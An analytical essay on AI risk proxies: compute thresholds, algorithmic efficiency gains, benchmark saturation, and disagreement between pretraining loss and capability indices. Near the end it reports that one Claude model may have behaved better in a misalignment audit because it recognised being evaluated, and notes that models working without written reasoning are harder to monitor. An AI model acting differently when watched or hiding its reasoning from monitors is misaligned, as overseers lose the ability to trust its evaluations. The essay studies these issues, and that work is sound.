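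Heim and Koessler defend compute thresholds as an initial filter. Compute is easy to forecast, and outsiders such as cloud providers can verify it without learning trade secrets. The threshold is hard to evade because a developer who uses less compute generally gets a weaker model. And since compute costs money, a high threshold spares most small companies. Capability tests lack some of these advantages, as nobody can run one before the model exists. But Heim and Koessler call compute a "crude proxy" for capabilities and an even cruder one for risk, so they would use evaluations to choose safeguards.

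Sara Hooker's *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) questions whether compute tracks risk at all and warns that thresholds may quickly become obsolete. Scaling laws, the curves that relate compute to loss, are only observed regularities, so they may not continue. Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker's paper lacks nuance about what thresholds are for. They have a point, since a threshold that only selects models for evaluation doesn't have to rank them by risk. But obsolescence is a problem for this kind of filter too, because evaluation can correct the mistake of catching a harmless model but not the mistake of missing a dangerous one, which wouldn't be evaluated. Heim and Koessler accept that more efficient algorithms weaken the link between a given amount of compute and risk, but suggest that this may happen gradually, so their disagreement with Hooker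 is largely about how fast the link weakens.

### How quickly the same capability gets cheaper

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that developers need about six times less compute each year to reach the same capability. If the yearly gain is a factor of g, a capability that takes C operations today will take

C / g^t

operations in t years. At a sixfold gain, a capability that needed 10^26 operations needs 10^26 / 36, or about 2.8 × 10^24, two years later. That is less than a third of the EU's threshold. A model that California's law would have caught at the start could, two years on, have an equally capable successor that escapes both laws.

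Other estimates of the gain differ widely. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* warns that a static threshold can drift away from the capability it was meant to capture, and puts the gain at one doubling every 16 months, or about 1.7-fold a year. A LessWrong post, *catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, argues for a 60-fold gain a year.

| Yearly efficiency gain | Compute needed after two years, starting from 10^26 | Time until 10^25 is enough |
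|---|---|---|
| 1.7-fold | 3.5 × 10^25 | 4 years 5 months |
| 6-fold | 2.8 × 10^24 | 15 months |
| 60-fold | 2.8 × 10^22 | 7 months |

The 60-fold estimate is the least reliable. A commenter on the post objected that the results spanned a very wide interval and seemed sensitive to choices that shouldn't matter much. For one capability level, the estimate was still about 3,000-fold a year after an influential model was removed. But even at the slowest rate in the table, a fixed threshold is off by a factor of ten in under five years.

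A single yearly factor is also a simplification, because many algorithmic innovations help large training runs more than small ones (Davidson, 2026, *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*). In an example with invented numbers, Davidson describes a new model design that is 1.1 times as efficient as the old one at 10^20 operations and 4 times as efficient at 10^25. If most innovations are like this, a gain measured on the largest runs overstates what a developer well below the threshold can achieve, and it will take longer than the table suggests before developers can produce dangerous capabilities using little compute.

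In a rare public disclosure in December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models the company released that year took less than 10^26 operations to train. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that these included models that set new performance records, and that Kaplan attributes this to rapid algorithmic progress. According to the LessWrong user backslashN in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), Anthropic staff clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning, which also counts toward the total under SB 53.

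Most of the year's Claude models therefore appear to fall below California's definition of a frontier model. The law still covers Anthropic if it has trained even one model above the threshold, and someone replying to backslashN's post noted that the statement does not rule out that Anthropic's largest models used more compute. But according to the National Law Review, developers must publish a transparency report only when they release a new or substantially modified frontier model, so a model below the threshold would not trigger that duty, however capable it was.

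The disclosure could matter more for treaties. Many proposed agreements would monitor the large computing clusters that frontier training needs, and backslashN worries that smaller, unmonitored clusters may soon be enough to train dangerous models. Vladimir Nesov replies that this depends on how much compute the more dangerous capabilities take. If a top model needed 3 × 10^26 operations and newer methods save a factor of three, matching it still takes 10^26. On these guessed figures, that is ten times a treaty threshold of 10^25, so the treaty would still cover it. If efficiency improved sixfold a year, the compute needed would fall to the threshold in another 15 months.

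Efficiency is a reason to lower thresholds, but regulators also face pressure to raise them because training runs keep growing. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that 103 to 306 models will exceed the EU's threshold by the end of 2028. Epoch AI, a research institute, concludes that regulators will have to handle many models or raise the threshold over time. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected to a proposed US threshold of 10^25 FLOPs, saying it would burden smaller developers. *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that this threshold is about 100 times below the figure associated with leading models. But it is less than ten times below the training compute of most 2026 Claude models, so a threshold far below the largest training runs may not be low for a capable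 model.

Whether a training compute threshold should rise or fall over time depends on what makes a model dangerous. If a certain level of skill is enough to build a weapon, the threshold should fall as models need less compute to reach that level. If society's defences improve faster than the skill spreads, the threshold could rise. Heim and Koessler list both considerations and do not think the direction is obvious.

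California's Department of Technology must report to the legislature by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, on whether to update the definition of a frontier model. *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* requires the department to consider whether developers can know before training that the law will apply to them, how simple the definition is, and whether outsiders can verify it. All these criteria favour compute over capability tests, despite the drift. But at a sixfold yearly gain, a threshold reviewed annually would be up to six times too high by the next review. Scholefield and colleagues note that Heim and Koessler suggest revisions as often as "every couple of months", which would keep the error to about 35%.

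### A moving bottleneck

Suppose that regulators replaced compute with a perfect measure of one dangerous skill. Its relation to harm could still change, because most serious harms take several skills. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, build on Murray and colleagues' method and write the expected yearly harm from one type of attack as

E[H] = N × P × h

where N is the number of attempts per year, P the chance that an attempt succeeds, and h the harm from each success. If an attack has K steps and all of them are necessary, then

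P = p₁ × p₂ × … × p_K

where each p is the chance of completing that step once the earlier ones have succeeded.

If the three steps of an attack have chances of success of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.5, the whole attack succeeds with probability 0.005. If a new model raises the first step's chance to 0.9, the attack's chance rises to 0.045, an increase of 0.04. But if an earlier model had already raised the second step's chance to 0.9, the same improvement in the first step would raise the attack's chance from 0.045 to 0.405, an increase of 0.36. The same test of the first step would show the same rise in both cases, but the rise adds nine times as much risk in the second case.

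The chance of success grows ninefold in both cases, so a proxy can keep a steady relation to the logarithm of risk while its relation to expected deaths changes. An analyst who only wants to know whether a model multiplies the danger can ignore the other steps, provided they stay fixed while the model changes. Estimating how many additional deaths to expect requires taking those steps into account.

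Once the first two steps each have a 0.9 chance of success, further improvement on the first makes little difference. Even a perfect score on its test would add only 0.045 to the overall chance of success. Raising the third step from 0.5 to 0.9 would now add 0.324, though at the start it would have added only 0.004. A test of the third step is therefore now the most informative, but nobody had much reason to build one when the programme began.

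Drift can also make a proxy less sensitive. Anterola and colleagues give the example of attackers who can enter a network either by phishing (tricking someone into giving them access) or by exploiting a software vulnerability. The chance of getting in is then

1 − (1 − p_phish)(1 − p_vuln)

If the software route works 10% of the time, raising the success rate of phishing from 0.1 to 0.9 increases the chance of entry by 0.72. If the software route already works 90% of the time, the increase is only 0.08, because attackers can usually get in without phishing. Growing capabilities can therefore make a test score more or less alarming, depending on whether the new skills complement the tested skill or substitute for it.

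An analyst who measures every step can calculate this kind of drift in advance. Anterola and colleagues do so only roughly, since their risk model uses the same step probabilities for all attackers and neglects correlations between the steps. Novices and professionals get stuck at different steps. An AI model that writes good malicious code might remove a novice's bottleneck but do little for a professional, who can already write it. The number of attempts may rise too, because an easier attack will probably attract more people. If an AI model raises P ninefold and N doubles as a result, expected harm grows 18-fold, but no test of the AI model would show the doubling of N.

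### Saturated tests

A test saturates when models score so close to the maximum that it can no longer tell them apart. Ho and colleagues observe that most AI benchmarks saturate within years or even months of their introduction.

A common way to describe the relation between capability and score is the logistic curve

score = 1 / (1 + e^−(C − D))

where C is the model's capability and D the difficulty of the test, on the same scale. The curve is steep where the two are equal and flat at both ends. The table below applies it to a test of 200 questions. Its last column divides each gain by its standard error, treating the two models' scores as independent; a value below about 2 could easily be chance.

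| Capability above test difficulty (C − D) | Expected score | Gain over the previous model | Gain in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | – | – |
| 1 | 73.1% | 23.1 points | 4.9 |
| 2 | 88.1% | 15.0 points | 3.9 |
| 3 | 95.3% | 7.2 points | 2.6 |
| 4 | 98.2% | 2.9 points | 1.7 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 1.1 points | 1.0 |

Each model in the table is ahead of the previous one by the same amount, but someone who looked only at the scores would conclude that progress had nearly stopped. Faulty questions make this worse. If 3% of the answers in the key are wrong, a perfect model scores 97%, and the scores no longer distinguish the last two models in the table from one that is only very good.

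Saturation makes it hard to set a threshold that separates dangerous models from the rest. Suppose the dangerous level of capability is 5 on this scale. A regulator who sets the threshold at 98% will catch many models that are not dangerous, while one who sets it at 99.3% will miss about half of the models that are only just dangerous, because they get a question or two wrong by bad luck. The old test can still clear a model that scores low on it, but few frontier models will score that low.

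The remedy is a harder test, but a new test has no record linking its scores to risk. If a trial found that models scoring 80% on the old test gave novices little help, that finding doesn't directly apply to a model scoring 40% on the new one. Ho and colleagues put models and benchmarks on a single scale, so that models can be compared even if they took different tests. In the example, suppose the new test has difficulty 4. The model at capability 3 scores 95% on the old test and 27% on the new one, which shows how scores on the two tests correspond. Analysts can link a series of tests this way, but only if the tests measure the same ability. If the old test rewards knowledge of biology and the new one rewards planning, the shared scale combines two different abilities, and a finding about uplift from the old test may not apply to the new one.

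Tests that measure the length of tasks a model can complete have the same problem. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it completes half the time. The essay *My picture of the present in AI* reports that METR's older set of tasks has mostly saturated for estimating time horizons, and METR has since moved to harder tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, published in November 2026 by METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, reports that measuring these capabilities is also becoming more difficult.

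Their update puts the doubling time of the horizon at about 3.6 months, which limits how long a test stays useful. If the longest tasks in a set take 16 times as long as the current horizon, the horizon reaches them after four doublings, or a little over 14 months. Doubling the length of the longest tasks adds only another 3.6 months, but the skilled people who attempt them for comparison need about twice the time.

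### Results that arrive late

The doubling time also shows how quickly a validation study goes out of date. Suppose that researchers want to test whether a benchmark predicts uplift. They choose the best model available, then take nine months to recruit participants, run the trial, analyse the results and publish them. In that time the horizon doubles 2.5 times, which makes it about 5.7 times as long. If the chosen model has a four-hour horizon, the best models will have a horizon of about 23 hours when the study is published. If a follow-up takes another nine months, the best models will by then have a horizon 32 times as long as that of the model in the first study.

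A result that arrives late can still be correct. If novices got little help from models that scored 60 on some benchmark, they will probably get little help from later models that score 60, provided the score means the same thing. But regulators mostly want to know about the newest models, whose scores lie outside the range the study covered.

Suppose 5% of participants completed a dangerous task with a model that scored 40, and 10% did so with a model that scored 60. The newest model scores 90. If success rises by five percentage points for every 20 points on the benchmark, about 18% will succeed with the newest model. If success doubles for every 20 points, about 28% will. Both curves fit the two known results exactly. A larger trial would measure those two results more precisely, but an analyst still would not know which curve to use at 90.

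Developers have access to their models before release, so they could start a trial then and have some of the results by the time the public can use the model. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) presents SB 53 as an attempt to get such evidence sooner, by having companies disclose what supports their risk management and letting public bodies check it. Researchers could also run quick tests on every model and a slow trial on one model a year, using each trial to correct how they interpret the quick tests. This would help, but between trials they would still have to assume that the relation between the quick tests and risk is changing as it did before.

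### When drift can be corrected

The third premise of the argument against validation in advance is too strong, because analysts can correct for drift that they can predict. If the compute needed for a given capability reliably fell sixfold a year, a legislature could write the decline into the law, lowering a threshold of 10^26 operations to 1.7 × 10^25 after one year and 2.8 × 10^24 after two. Baker and Kramer thought such corrections were seldom possible in medicine. But efficiency gains have at least been large and in one direction, so even a rough correction is probably better than a fixed threshold.

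The correction fails when the rate changes. Reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, are a good test of this. OpenAI released the first widely used one in September 2024, and developers have since put much more effort into the reinforcement learning that produces them. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its capability index, which combines many benchmarks, began to rise 90% faster in April 2024.

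An analyst who had projected the old trend forward from that month would have seen the index reach the level forecast for April 2026 in less than 13 months, about 11 months early. A regulator who had timed new safeguards by that forecast would have introduced them almost a year late.

The analyst also would not have noticed the change at once. If the index had been rising by 8 points a year, six months at the faster rate would have put it only 3.6 points above the old trend. Epoch AI's uncertainty interval for a single model, Gemini 3 Pro, is almost 7 points wide. Even in hindsight, the date of the change is uncertain. Epoch AI compares its result with a similar acceleration in METR's time horizons, but that acceleration was only 40% and came in October 2024.

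The change may not have reached all developers at the same time. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* argues that the acceleration of 2024 was specific to OpenAI's models, which led the field at the time. Anthropic's models did not speed up then, but their rate of progress roughly doubled in late 2025. If so, a correction based on the industry's best models would have been too high for Anthropic for more than a year. A correction based on Anthropic's own past would then have stopped working in late 2025, just as the company took the lead.

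Reasoning models also changed what analysts need to count. In 2024 Heim and Koessler advised regulators to count only the compute of the main training run, because scaling laws describe only this stage and because fine-tuning usually takes about 1% as much compute, or at most 14% in the cases they knew of. They acknowledged that later improvements can be worth a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. The argument that the later stages are small gets weaker as developers use more compute for reinforcement learning. SB 53's broader definition avoids that problem, but scaling laws for the main training run still don't predict how capability grows with the total compute it counts.

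How to correct for the next change depends on what caused the last one. Many observers attribute Anthropic's recent acceleration to AI systems that help with the company's own research, but nostalgebraist suspects that it comes from large-scale reinforcement learning on reasoning, which arrived a year later than at OpenAI. The capability scores recorded so far are compatible with both explanations. If nostalgebraist is right, the acceleration happened once, and an analyst can use the new, steeper trend as before. If AI is speeding up its own development, better models may produce further accelerations, and even the steeper trend would then underestimate progress.

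## Pretraining loss and capability indices: two proxies that disagree

Pretraining loss can help separate these two explanations. A capability score goes up whether a model learned more in pretraining or in reinforcement learning, but loss reflects only pretraining. Developers usually keep their loss figures secret, but on 22 November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's figures going back to GPT-3.5 and proposed that developers use loss to decide when to slow down. Kaplan replied on 4 December with Anthropic's figures and argued that loss is not enough. Nobody has tested loss or capability indices against harm, but the two sets of figures show where the two proxies agree or disagree about a model.

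### What log-perplexity measures

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to every token that could come next. As Raschka explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (2026), the tester looks up the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, takes the negative natural logarithm, and averages the results. Suppose a text has four tokens, and the model gave them probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.8 and 0.1. Its log-perplexity is

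(0.69 + 1.39 + 0.22 + 2.30) / 4 = 1.15

A perfect predictor would score zero. The last token, to which the model assigned a probability of only 0.1, accounts for half of the total. Raising that probability to 0.2 would lower the average by 0.17, while raising the third token's from 0.8 to 0.9 would lower it by only 0.03.

Pretraining loss depends on the text as well as the model, since some texts are easier to predict. OpenAI uses a fixed set of code from its own codebase, according to *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR by Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026). The online notes *GPT 4.5* quote members of that model's team explaining that OpenAI uses this code because it has never been public, so a model can't have memorised it. Anthropic tests its models on Anthropic's own code, so its lower losses (around 0.25, compared with around 0.8 for OpenAI)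 don't mean that its models predict better. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report on Kaplan's post, notes that readers can compare only the slopes of the two companies' curves.

### Pachocki's case for loss

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that most AI techniques harness an intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a model to predict a very large body of data. Prediction is equivalent to compression, because a program can give likely tokens short codes and unlikely ones long codes. If Pachocki is right about where the intelligence comes from, a measure of prediction tracks the source of a model's abilities.

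Loss also avoids some of the problems with benchmarks. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) lists Pachocki's reasons for using it: one number summarises a broad range of abilities, saturates less easily than a benchmark, and can give early warning of abilities that nobody has tested for. Developers can also measure loss before they begin reinforcement learning, which may bring its own risks. He proposes that developers adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and that each commit not to cross a limit until it can understand and monitor its models' behaviour well enough.

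The values Pachocki gives start at about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" between 0.68 and 0.70. OpenAI's best released model, GPT-6.2 Astra, is at 0.761, and a model that was unreleased in November is at 0.732.

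The improvement per token looks small. A loss of 0.99 corresponds to a typical (geometric mean) probability of 37% for the right token, and a loss of 0.76 to 47%. The second model can do new mathematics and the first can't, but we can't derive that difference from the losses and know of it only from observing the models.

### How a capability index is built

A capability index starts from finished models and their test results. Ho and colleagues, whose method underlies the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), add one term to the logistic curve that describes how a test saturates:

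score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C and D are again capability and difficulty. The new term, α, is the slope, which is steep if the benchmark's questions are all about equally hard. A model whose capability is half a unit above a benchmark's difficulty scores 62% if the slope is 1 and 82% if it is 3.

Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible model-benchmark combinations. They estimated the model capabilities and the benchmark difficulties and slopes that best reproduced those scores. The missing scores matter little as long as enough models have taken overlapping sets of tests, and they excluded any model with results on three or fewer benchmarks.

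The solution does not determine the scale, because adding 5 to every C and every D changes no predicted score, and neither does doubling every C and D while halving every slope. Someone has to choose values for two points, as with the freezing and boiling points of water on a thermometer. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI capabilities, says that the ECI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Twenty points is therefore the distance between those two models, and a score does not by itself show how dangerous a model is.

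Ho and colleagues acknowledge that a single number can't fully capture a model's capabilities, and that they assumed it could for simplicity. The residuals show the limits of this assumption. Claude models did better than the formula predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, reports overall scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Claude Fable 5.1. On software engineering alone, Fable leads 167 to 164. An index with a few more coding benchmarks could have put Fable first.

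Anthropic computes its own version of the index from internal and public benchmarks, according to the notes *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 on both versions, but Fable 5.1 scores 174.6 on Anthropic's, more than ten points above its score on Epoch AI's. Test conditions may explain part of the gap, since 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic tested Claude models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's models in their public one. Fable 5.1 would exceed a threshold of 170 on Anthropic's version but not on Epoch AI's.

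Some evidence suggests that the index measures more than skill at benchmarks. Ho and colleagues fitted a line predicting the logarithm of METR's time horizon from estimated capability, using about 60% of the models that had both measures. On the remaining models, estimated capability accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm (R² = 0.85), compared with a median of 62% for single benchmarks. This is convergent validity, though both measures come from tests with checkable answers, and real-world harm can't be scored that way.

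### Four models in two orders

Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool, for example for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. He mainly objects that it leaves out reinforcement learning. The table gives the figures that 凤凰网 reports from his post for four OpenAI models, with scores from Anthropic's version of the index. oaoage reports the same values.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Index score | Rank by loss | Rank by index |
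|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 1 | 3 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 2 | 1 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 3 (tied) | 2 |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 3 (tied) | 4 |

GPT-4.5 has clearly the lowest loss of the four models, and the other three are nearly the same. But o1 and o3 both score higher than GPT-4.5 on the capability index, and o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o. A loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model.

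GPT-4.5 was a bigger pretraining effort, while o1 and o3 are reasoning models trained with much more reinforcement learning. From GPT-4o to GPT-4.5, loss fell by 0.028 and the index rose by 10 points. At that rate, the 0.002 fall in loss from GPT-4o to o3 should have raised the index by less than one point. The other 21 points or so of o3's gain must have come from something other than pretraining. The rate is rough because GPT-4.5 also went through later training, but no plausible correction would explain a difference that large.

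Anthropic's models show the same thing without a change of company or a much larger model. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of 0.279, but their index scores rose from 130 to 132.9 to 140.5.

The scores come from Anthropic, one of the two parties to the argument, so it helps that Ho and colleagues had published estimates for the same OpenAI models a year earlier. Those estimates also rank the models, from highest to lowest, as o3, o1, GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o. If we rescale them so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, the four models score about 147, 141, 137 and 129, within about two points of Anthropic's figures. This agreement is stronger evidence against an error or a biased choice of tests by Anthropic than for the index itself, because both sets of scores use the same method and probably many of the same benchmarks.

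Kaplan's other objections are to rules that limit loss. He argues that developers could manipulate their loss figures and that a limit would push them towards heavier reinforcement learning. He still considers loss a better guide to capability than training compute.

### The break of February 2026

OpenAI published losses for 13 models. Cotra and colleagues fitted two joined straight lines to the losses, leaving out the unreleased model. Up to February 2026 the loss fell by about 0.022 a year, and after that by about 0.156 a year, or 7.1 times as fast. METR later gave a range of four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend, according to *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) on the Swedish news site Techkoll.

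The difference matters to anyone planning around Pachocki's values. A model at 0.732 would reach 0.70 in about two and a half months at the new rate, compared with 17 months at the old rate.

Neither the ECI nor METR's own capability index shows a break at that time. OpenAI's index scores had begun rising faster in 2024, when reasoning models arrived, while its loss stayed almost flat. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. Someone tracking only loss would have concluded that OpenAI made hardly any progress in the years when its models learned to reason, while someone tracking only the index would have missed the acceleration of 2026.

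If the index were a smooth function of loss, even a curved one, the break in loss should also appear in the index. The index would change at a rate of f′(L) × dL/dt, where L is the loss and f(L) is the index. Since f′(L) is the same just before and just after the break, a sevenfold increase in dL/dt should speed up the index sevenfold too. A strongly curved f could hide this over the following months, especially with so few models, but the simpler conclusion is that the index depends on something besides loss.

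In a 5 December note, Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich of METR suggested, according to Techkoll's summary, that models also differ in how well they use additional output tokens, the text they write while working on a problem. METR describes the note as less thoroughly reviewed than its reports. Progress in that skill can raise benchmark results while the base model's loss barely changes. METR's index and the ECI both allow flexible use of output tokens, so both reflect that progress.

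Suppose the index rises by 10 points a year (the numbers here are invented). In 2025, one point comes from better base models and nine from better use of tokens. In 2026, seven come from better base models and three from better use of tokens. Pretraining's contribution has grown sevenfold, but the index still rises in a straight line.

A weakness of the hypothesis in this example is that gains in token use had to slow down just as pretraining sped up, and by about the same amount. That could happen if a company moved researchers and computers from one to the other, but the note offers only a possible explanation. Researchers could test the hypothesis by giving all 13 models benchmarks that they must answer immediately, without written reasoning. If it is right, those scores should start rising faster in 2026. Encouragingly, 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI found models can complete more tasks without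 written reasoning as their loss falls.

A test's rules can change the trend it shows. In *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, Epoch AI looked for a speed-up around the arrival of reasoning models in four measures and found it in three. The exception was an index built from WeirdML V2, which gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no external tools. Epoch AI suggests this is because developers hadn't aimed their reinforcement learning at such conditions. But it had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so it might have missed a speed-up in this index.

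The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of OpenAI's curve may be an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts it but considers it possible, and notes that OpenAI admits its set of test code is small. He also mentions a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for the new tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, introduced with GPT-4o. If the new tokenizer cuts the same code into 5% fewer tokens, each token carries more information, and GPT-4's loss of 0.91 becomes about 0.96 on the new count. GPT-4o's 0.904 would then be an improvement of 0.054 instead of 0.006. This kind of error would make the years before 2026 look flatter than they were and exaggerate the break. It could not create a break in February 2026, because GPT-4o came out in 2024.

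A change in training data is harder to rule out. OpenAI tests only on code, and Raschka lists the share of code in the training mix among the things developers can still tune. Adding more code would lower the loss on code faster than it improved the model in general.

Anthropic's figures offer a partial check, since they come from a different company and a different set of code. Its loss fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.250 for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, or about 0.020 a year. By November an unreleased model had reached 0.225, a fall of about 0.043 a year. This comparison overstates the recent rate, because developers have models months before releasing them. METR also finds that Anthropic's loss seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's. Some of the acceleration is therefore probably real, but a shift towards code at both companies would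 produce the same pattern.

The LessWrong user gw accepts that the break is real and explains it as the delayed effect of human work. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described its model of about March 2026, code-named Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. In gw's account, the company could then apply all of that research, with computing power it had already built up, in a few training runs over five or six months. gw doesn't claim to know that this happened, but calls it the null hypothesis and faults METR for leaving it out.

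This account fits the dates well. If gw is right, the fall in OpenAI's loss should slow once the backlog runs out, from 0.156 a year towards something like the average of about 0.057 a year over the four years from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra. If AI systems are speeding up pretraining research, the rate should stay high or rise further. Pachocki thinks a similar avalanche of advances in pretraining is conceivable as soon as 2027. If it came that soon, it would count against the backlog theory.

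gw's account says why loss fell but not why the indices didn't follow, so it competes with the idea of an artefact and not with METR's hypothesis. The most likely story combines the two: OpenAI caught up on pretraining after years in which most of its gains had come from reasoning.

The argument over Anthropic's speed-up in late 2025 is unresolved. The pretraining loss of Anthropic's models fell by about 0.025 a year between Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 and Mythos Preview, only a little faster than the 0.020 a year between March 2023 and February 2024. This gives some support to nostalgebraist's argument, since a speed-up from reinforcement learning wouldn't change the pretraining loss. But two values 14 months apart can't show whether most of the fall came near the end of that period.

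### Which capability appears at which loss

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for decades that advanced AI could kill everyone, made a different objection to Pachocki's chart. In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, he wrote that "not one soul upon the Earth predicted" which capabilities would appear at which loss. Pachocki could match groundbreaking mathematics to a loss of about 0.76 only after it had happened. Anyone with a dozen points and a free choice of milestones can add such labels to a falling curve afterwards.

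Developers can predict loss, often before a training run begins. The GPT-4.5 team, quoted in *GPT 4.5*, called this one of the two defining features of the GPT models. The other was that lower loss means greater intelligence in "intangible, amazing, mysterious ways". A regulator needs to predict capabilities from loss as precisely as developers predict loss. A forecast that the next model will reach a loss of 0.70 is of little use for biosecurity if nobody can say whether a model with that loss could guide a novice through making a virus.

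Pachocki predicts "transformative capabilities" at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, but that term is so broad that almost any impressive result would confirm the prediction. A testable prediction would specify a task, a success rate, and how much reinforcement learning the model will have had. Without knowing the amount of reinforcement learning, we could not infer the model's capability from even a correct forecast of its loss. GPT-4o and o3, for example, have almost the same loss but are 22 index points apart.

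Yudkowsky's objection also applies to capability indices, though less strongly. Nobody has predicted that a model will gain a particular dangerous ability at an ECI of 175. But an index score does imply a specific expected score on every benchmark in the set, including those the model hasn't taken, which further testing can prove wrong. The index therefore has a record of predicting results on other benchmarks, but not of predicting harm.

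### When neither proxy has been tested against harm

If two proxies both rise with the same risk, they must rank models in the same order. Loss and the index rank GPT-4.5 and o3 in opposite orders. Even without data on harm, we can therefore conclude that, for any given risk, at least one of them ranks these two models incorrectly. Under Prentice's criterion for surrogates, if loss alone were a valid proxy, GPT-4o and o3 would have to be almost equally dangerous.

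The disagreement between the proxies does not show which one is wrong. Kaplan judges loss by how well it tracks the index, which assumes that the index is the better measure of risk. This is reasonable for misuse, because criminals use finished models and benefit from everything the models learned through reinforcement learning, but it may not hold for every risk. Developers watch for misbehaviour partly by reading the reasoning that models write out, so a model that can do more without writing anything down is harder to monitor. If OpenAI is right that this ability grows as loss falls, GPT-4.5 could be the harder model to monitor, despite its lower index score.

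凤凰网 gives both pretraining loss and a capability index for seven Claude models from June to November 2026, three of them unreleased. The two measures put the models in the same order in 20 of the 21 possible pairs. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because any two measures that improve over time would agree in this way, and sorting the seven models by date gives almost the same order.

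Two proxies can also agree and both miss part of the risk. Fable 5.2 is ahead of Opus 5.5 on both, with a loss of 0.237 against 0.243 and an index score of 179.4 against 177.4. Yet it also behaved slightly better in Anthropic's automated audit of misaligned behaviour, scoring 2.67 against 2.79 (lower is better). Kaplan treats this result as preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 also showed the most evaluation awareness of the models compared and may have behaved well because it recognised the audit. Loss and the index both measure capability, so they can't show a change in propensity even when they agree.

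A pair of proxies is still useful for noticing drift. As long as loss and the index move together, an analyst has no particular reason to think the meaning of either has changed. When only one moves, as in 2024 and again in 2026, something about how developers make models has changed, and any earlier finding that tied one of the proxies to a risk needs rechecking. The analyst can notice this within months, without waiting for anyone to be harmed.

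## Whether benchmarks can tell one risk from another

Pretraining loss and capability indices both describe a model's general ability. Regulators and companies also need to know about particular dangers, because a model that could help someone make a virus calls for different precautions from one that could shut down a power grid. They therefore use tests with names such as "biosecurity" and "cybersecurity". But tests with different names can measure the same thing. Assuming they don't is a mistake psychologists call the jangle fallacy. A proxy for a specific risk has to provide information that a general score doesn't.

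### The general and specific parts of a score

The simplest latent factor model splits a test score into two parts:

score = λg + s

where g is the model's general ability, λ (the loading) is how strongly the test depends on it, and s is the part specific to that test. Kearns uses a version with several abilities in place of g. If the scores and g each have a variance of 1, λ is also the correlation between the score and g, and s accounts for 1 − λ² of the variance in scores.

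Suppose a biology test and a cyber test each correlate at 0.9 with a model's general ability (g), and their specific parts are unrelated. The two tests then correlate with each other at 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. If novices' success in a biology trial also correlates at 0.9 with the g of the model they use, then by the same reasoning it will correlate at 0.81 with that model's cyber score. Researchers could then easily validate the cyber test as a proxy for biological risk, even though it contains no biology.

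Only the remaining 19% of the variance can tell the two risks apart. An analyst can isolate it with a partial correlation, which means predicting each score from g, subtracting the prediction, and correlating what is left. For a biology test b and a cyber test c, this gives

r(b, c given g) = (r_bc − r_bg × r_cg) / √((1 − r_bg²)(1 − r_cg²))

In the example, the numerator is 0.81 − 0.81, so the partial correlation is zero. If the two tests had correlated at 0.90 instead, the partial correlation would be 0.09 / 0.19, or about 0.47, and the tests would have something in common beyond general ability.

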